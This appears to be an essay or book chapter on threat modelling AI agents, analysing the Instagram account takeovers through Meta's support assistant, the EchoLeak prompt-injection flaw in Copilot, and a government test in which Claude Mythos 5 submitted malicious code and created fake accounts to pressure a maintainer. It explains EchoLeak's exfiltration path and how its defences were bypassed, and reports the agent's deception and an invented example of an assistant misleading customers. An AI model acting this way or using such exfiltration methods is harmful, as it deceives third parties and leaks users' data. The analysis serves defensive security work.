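An experiment can measure only the failures that its designers decided to look for. Incidents are messier, but they show failures that reached real systems and people who had not agreed to take part. Three from 2025 and 2026 left good records:

- In spring 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send password reset links to their own email addresses.
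- In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's mail and files, leak internal data. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Its number in the public CVE catalogue is CVE-2025-32711.
- In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models.

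| | Meta's assistant | EchoLeak | The institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The assistant, acting for whoever opened the chat | Copilot, acting for an employee | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Object reached | Instagram accounts | Mail, files and chats that the employee could read | A software project and its maintainer |
| Authority used | Meta's power to reset passwords | The employee's right to read | Internet access from the institute |
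| Boundary that failed | A check that the email address belonged to the account | The line between outside text and internal data, then the controls on outgoing data | The edge of the test, which the internet connection left open |
| Would a conventional threat model have found it? | Yes | Only the second half | Not a model of the institute's own system |

The last row is hardest to fill in, because anyone who knows how an attack worked can easily believe they would have foreseen it. It helps to imagine an ordinary program in the model's place, as Bishop Fox did with its travel agent. If the incident could still happen, a conventional threat model should cover it.

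### The Instagram takeovers

According to Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), Meta rolled out the assistant in March 2026 for people locked out of their accounts, who had long lacked human support. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people affected. Some attackers may have started earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

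According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, a locked-out user could ask the assistant to send a reset link to their email address. The system should have checked that the address belonged to the account, but it didn't do so properly because of "a bug in a separate code path", and it sent links to addresses unconnected with the account. Meta maintains that the assistant itself "functioned as intended".

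The link let an attacker in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Engadget had reported researchers' claims that accounts with this protection were also breached, but Meta's letter contradicts them. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents, according to which the attack affected about 34,000 accounts and breached 20,000 of them. Two-factor authentication may explain why some of the affected accounts were not breached. Meta describes its count of affected users as an upper bound, since some people who logged in after a reset may have been the rightful owners.

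If a web form replaced the assistant, asked for a user name and an email address, and sent the link to any address entered, an attacker could take over the same accounts. The attack doesn't need a model. The STRIDE table already lists spoofing for external entities, and pretending to own an account would be among the first examples an analyst wrote down.

Khaleej Times reports that experts who spoke to Reuters nevertheless classed the attack as prompt injection. Willison (2026) thinks it hardly qualifies, and quotes a message from a video of the attack in which the hacker asks the assistant to link a new address, supplies the user name and says thank you. Willison seems right, because the hacker was requesting the service the assistant existed to provide and didn't try to override its instructions. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift, also quoted by Khaleej Times, says Meta let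 the model take privileged actions without matching access controls, which is a better diagnosis.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) argues instead that many authorisation checks depended on the judgement of support workers rather than on software. A support worker would have been suspicious of a stranger redirecting a celebrity's email, and that check disappears when an agent takes over the job. This is a good warning for companies that replace staff with agents, but it fits Meta's case less well, because the assistant was filling a gap in human support and Meta describes the missing check as a fault in code.

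The article's remedy is also flawed, because its sample code refuses to change a recovery address unless the caller has logged in as the account's owner, and people who need account recovery usually can't log in. Meta plans to compare the address with the account's existing details before any reset. That works for someone who has forgotten a password, but someone who has also lost access to the mailbox needs some other proof of identity. Location is poor proof because it can be faked. According to Engadget, attackers had to match the account owner's location and did so with a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

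The system did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. The account existed and the email address worked, so a program that checks each argument separately, as ScopeGate does, could have allowed the call. A simpler tool would accept only the account name and send the link to the address on file.

A conventional threat model would therefore have included this threat, but it might not have prevented the takeovers. An analyst would have written that someone could request a reset for another person's account, a developer would have said that the code verifies the address, and they would have considered the threat handled. Meta writes that it will "fix the authentication check", which suggests that somebody had thought of the threat. To find the bug, someone had to try a mismatched address on every route to a password reset.

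Better monitoring could also have shortened the attack. The 20,225 accounts average about 450 a day over the six weeks in the official record. Stack Overflow points out that the same privileged action ran repeatedly for unrelated accounts. Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the attack, but Isaac and Tan quote internal documents showing that the company agreed to pause one experiment and keep "all other entrypoints" available. Meta is reviewing similar recovery processes, and each belongs on the list of routes to test.

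### EchoLeak

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the mail, files and chats that the employee can access and adding what it finds to the model's context. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can send email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the Aim Security team used this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business.
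2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The email's text leads the model to include an image in its answer, with internal data in the image's web address.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open a link or an attachment, but they do have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, the team reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw 9.3 for severity, which counts as critical.

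Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a "suid binary", a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. This is another confused deputy problem, and the intersection rule would not help, because the sender is not in the delegation chain. Microsoft (2025) notes that such attacks rely on the application having the same access as its user, and recommends finer permissions, such as labels that stop Copilot from reading sensitive files. These permissions limit what can leak, but an assistant that searches someone's work has to read most of it.

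An ordinary search engine in Copilot's place would only list the email among its results, so only the first half of the path depends on the model. The second half relies on a browser leaking data by loading an image, a risk web developers have long known about. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* records that Microsoft classified the flaw as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in output that another component uses. This describes the image in Copilot's answer well but not the email, which had no special elements to neutralise, only sentences that read like instructions to a human recipient.

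A team that used STRIDE without knowing about prompt injection would have listed information disclosure, and might have asked what Copilot's answers could load from the internet. Nothing in the method would have led the team to consider incoming email as a source of instructions.

Microsoft's engineers knew about prompt injection. Copilot had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from its answers and a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The attack got past all three. Willison (2025) had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products, though Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before this one. Microsoft's defences suggest that the company also took the threat seriously, but it overestimated how much they covered.

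The classifier was probabilistic, so some misses were to be expected. The other two controls were ordinary code with common kinds of flaws. The filter did not recognise every form of link, and one of the approved sites could fetch content from an unapproved one. A control in code guarantees only what its rule covers, so a team has to look for cases outside the rule before it can treat an action as blocked.

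Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only when the employee asks for it. They write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", but in their table of defences they mark this measure as unable to stop the zero-click leak. They ran no experiments, so the table reflects their judgement. The text is more convincing, since instructions in an email can't reach the model if the email never enters its context. The measure has a drawback: an employee who wants to compare a supplier's emailed quote with an internal budget would have to ask for the email, and would be exposed again while doing so.

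Fixing one leak does not remove the cause. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* discloses another Copilot flaw, since fixed, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through command injection. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026) describes a prompt injection in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, where the patch likewise closed one particular way for data to escape.

The same article begins with an imagined attack that combines EchoLeak's method with the result of the Instagram takeovers. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, and hidden text in the file leads the agent to change a customer's email address to the attacker's and trigger a password reset. If the user is allowed to make such changes, a check on their identity and permissions will pass. The article therefore proposes that software outside the model should make a signed record of the operation the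 user asked for, so that a tool can refuse any other operation.

This would stop the password reset. It probably wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, where the employee asked for an answer and the answer contained the leak. It also works only when the request names an operation, and "deal with my inbox" doesn't name one.

### When the agent is the attacker

In both of those cases the threat came from an outsider, but in the UK AI Security Institute's test it came from the agent itself. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

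The test ran with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards off, so it can't show how the model would behave in a product with those safeguards on, or on a task such as handling refunds.

Software projects commonly let strangers propose changes, and many public websites let anyone open an account. An agent can do both with little more than an internet connection. A project's maintainer could use a conventional threat model unchanged, since strangers submitting malicious code and one person pretending to be several are familiar threats, whether a human or a program is behind them.

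A threat model of the institute's own system might not have included this attack. Organisations usually consider what outsiders could do to their software and what accidents could do to their data. They don't usually consider that the software itself might choose to attack a third party. If the model were replaced with an ordinary script, the malicious code would appear only if a programmer had written the script to submit it.

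The hostile programs that worried Anderson's panel were also written by malicious users. OWASP's list for agents and many newer permission systems come closer to covering this case because they treat the agent itself as a possible adversary.

The accident row in Van hamme and colleagues' method doesn't cover it, because that row is for threats that involve no capability or intent, and an agent that invents people to pressure a maintainer uses considerable capability. The institute also replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this didn't lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the behaviour, and a model's answer about whether an action is wrong poorly predicts whether it will take that action.

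Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also stated more often that they were being tested, which raises the same doubt as in Anthropic's sandbox scenarios.

A threat model doesn't have to settle whether the model meant any harm. It can treat the agent as a separate threat source and ask what the model could do with the rights it has. For the refund assistant, the rows might look like this:

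| Threat source | What it has to work with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | The right to add a message to the mailbox | Claims that the manager approved a refund |
| Accident | All the assistant's rights, used by mistake | The assistant refunds the wrong order |
| The assistant itself | All the assistant's rights and everything the model can do with them | An employee asks for fewer open complaints, and the assistant tells customers that their claims have expired |

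The example in the bottom row is invented, but the access matrix permits it because the assistant is allowed to reply to customers. An employee who relies on the assistant's explanations when approving its actions may be misled. It is safer to show the employee the order record and the exact message, and to limit in code whom the assistant can contact.

For an agent with internet access, the list of objects should also include people and systems that the organisation doesn't own but the agent can reach. Methods that start from assets cover what the organisation could lose, and a stranger's software project isn't among the institute's assets.

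### How the incidents became public

Aim Security was looking for flaws in AI products and also develops protection against them. Meta sent its letters to state attorneys general after the news site 404 Media reported the takeovers. The institute and Anthropic published reports on a test they were directly involved in. A company can keep quiet about a similar failure if no outside researcher or journalist exposes it and no law requires disclosure.

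Some failures may also go unnoticed by the people they affect. Reddy and Gujral write that an employee hit by EchoLeak would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image. Customers had little to report, so the assurance that none were affected has to come from Microsoft's own investigation.

Counting published incidents therefore can't show how common these failures are. Calculating a rate would also require the number of people who used the assistant to recover their accounts, which Meta's letter doesn't state. The start date is uncertain too, since the Telegram reports put it in March and the filing puts it on 17 April. EchoLeak's score of 9.3 measures how severe the flaw was, not how likely anyone was to exploit it.

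A single incident is much better evidence that a path exists. It shows that a particular combination of model, harness and permissions allowed the failure, and a good report describes the path in enough detail for other teams to look for it in their own systems. The shop could ask its assistant for a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order, just as the Instagram attackers asked for a link to be sent to an address that wasn't on the account. It could also check whether an employee's screen loads images from outside addresses when it displays the assistant's answers. The shop would learn more about its own risk from either test than from the number of accounts that Meta lost.
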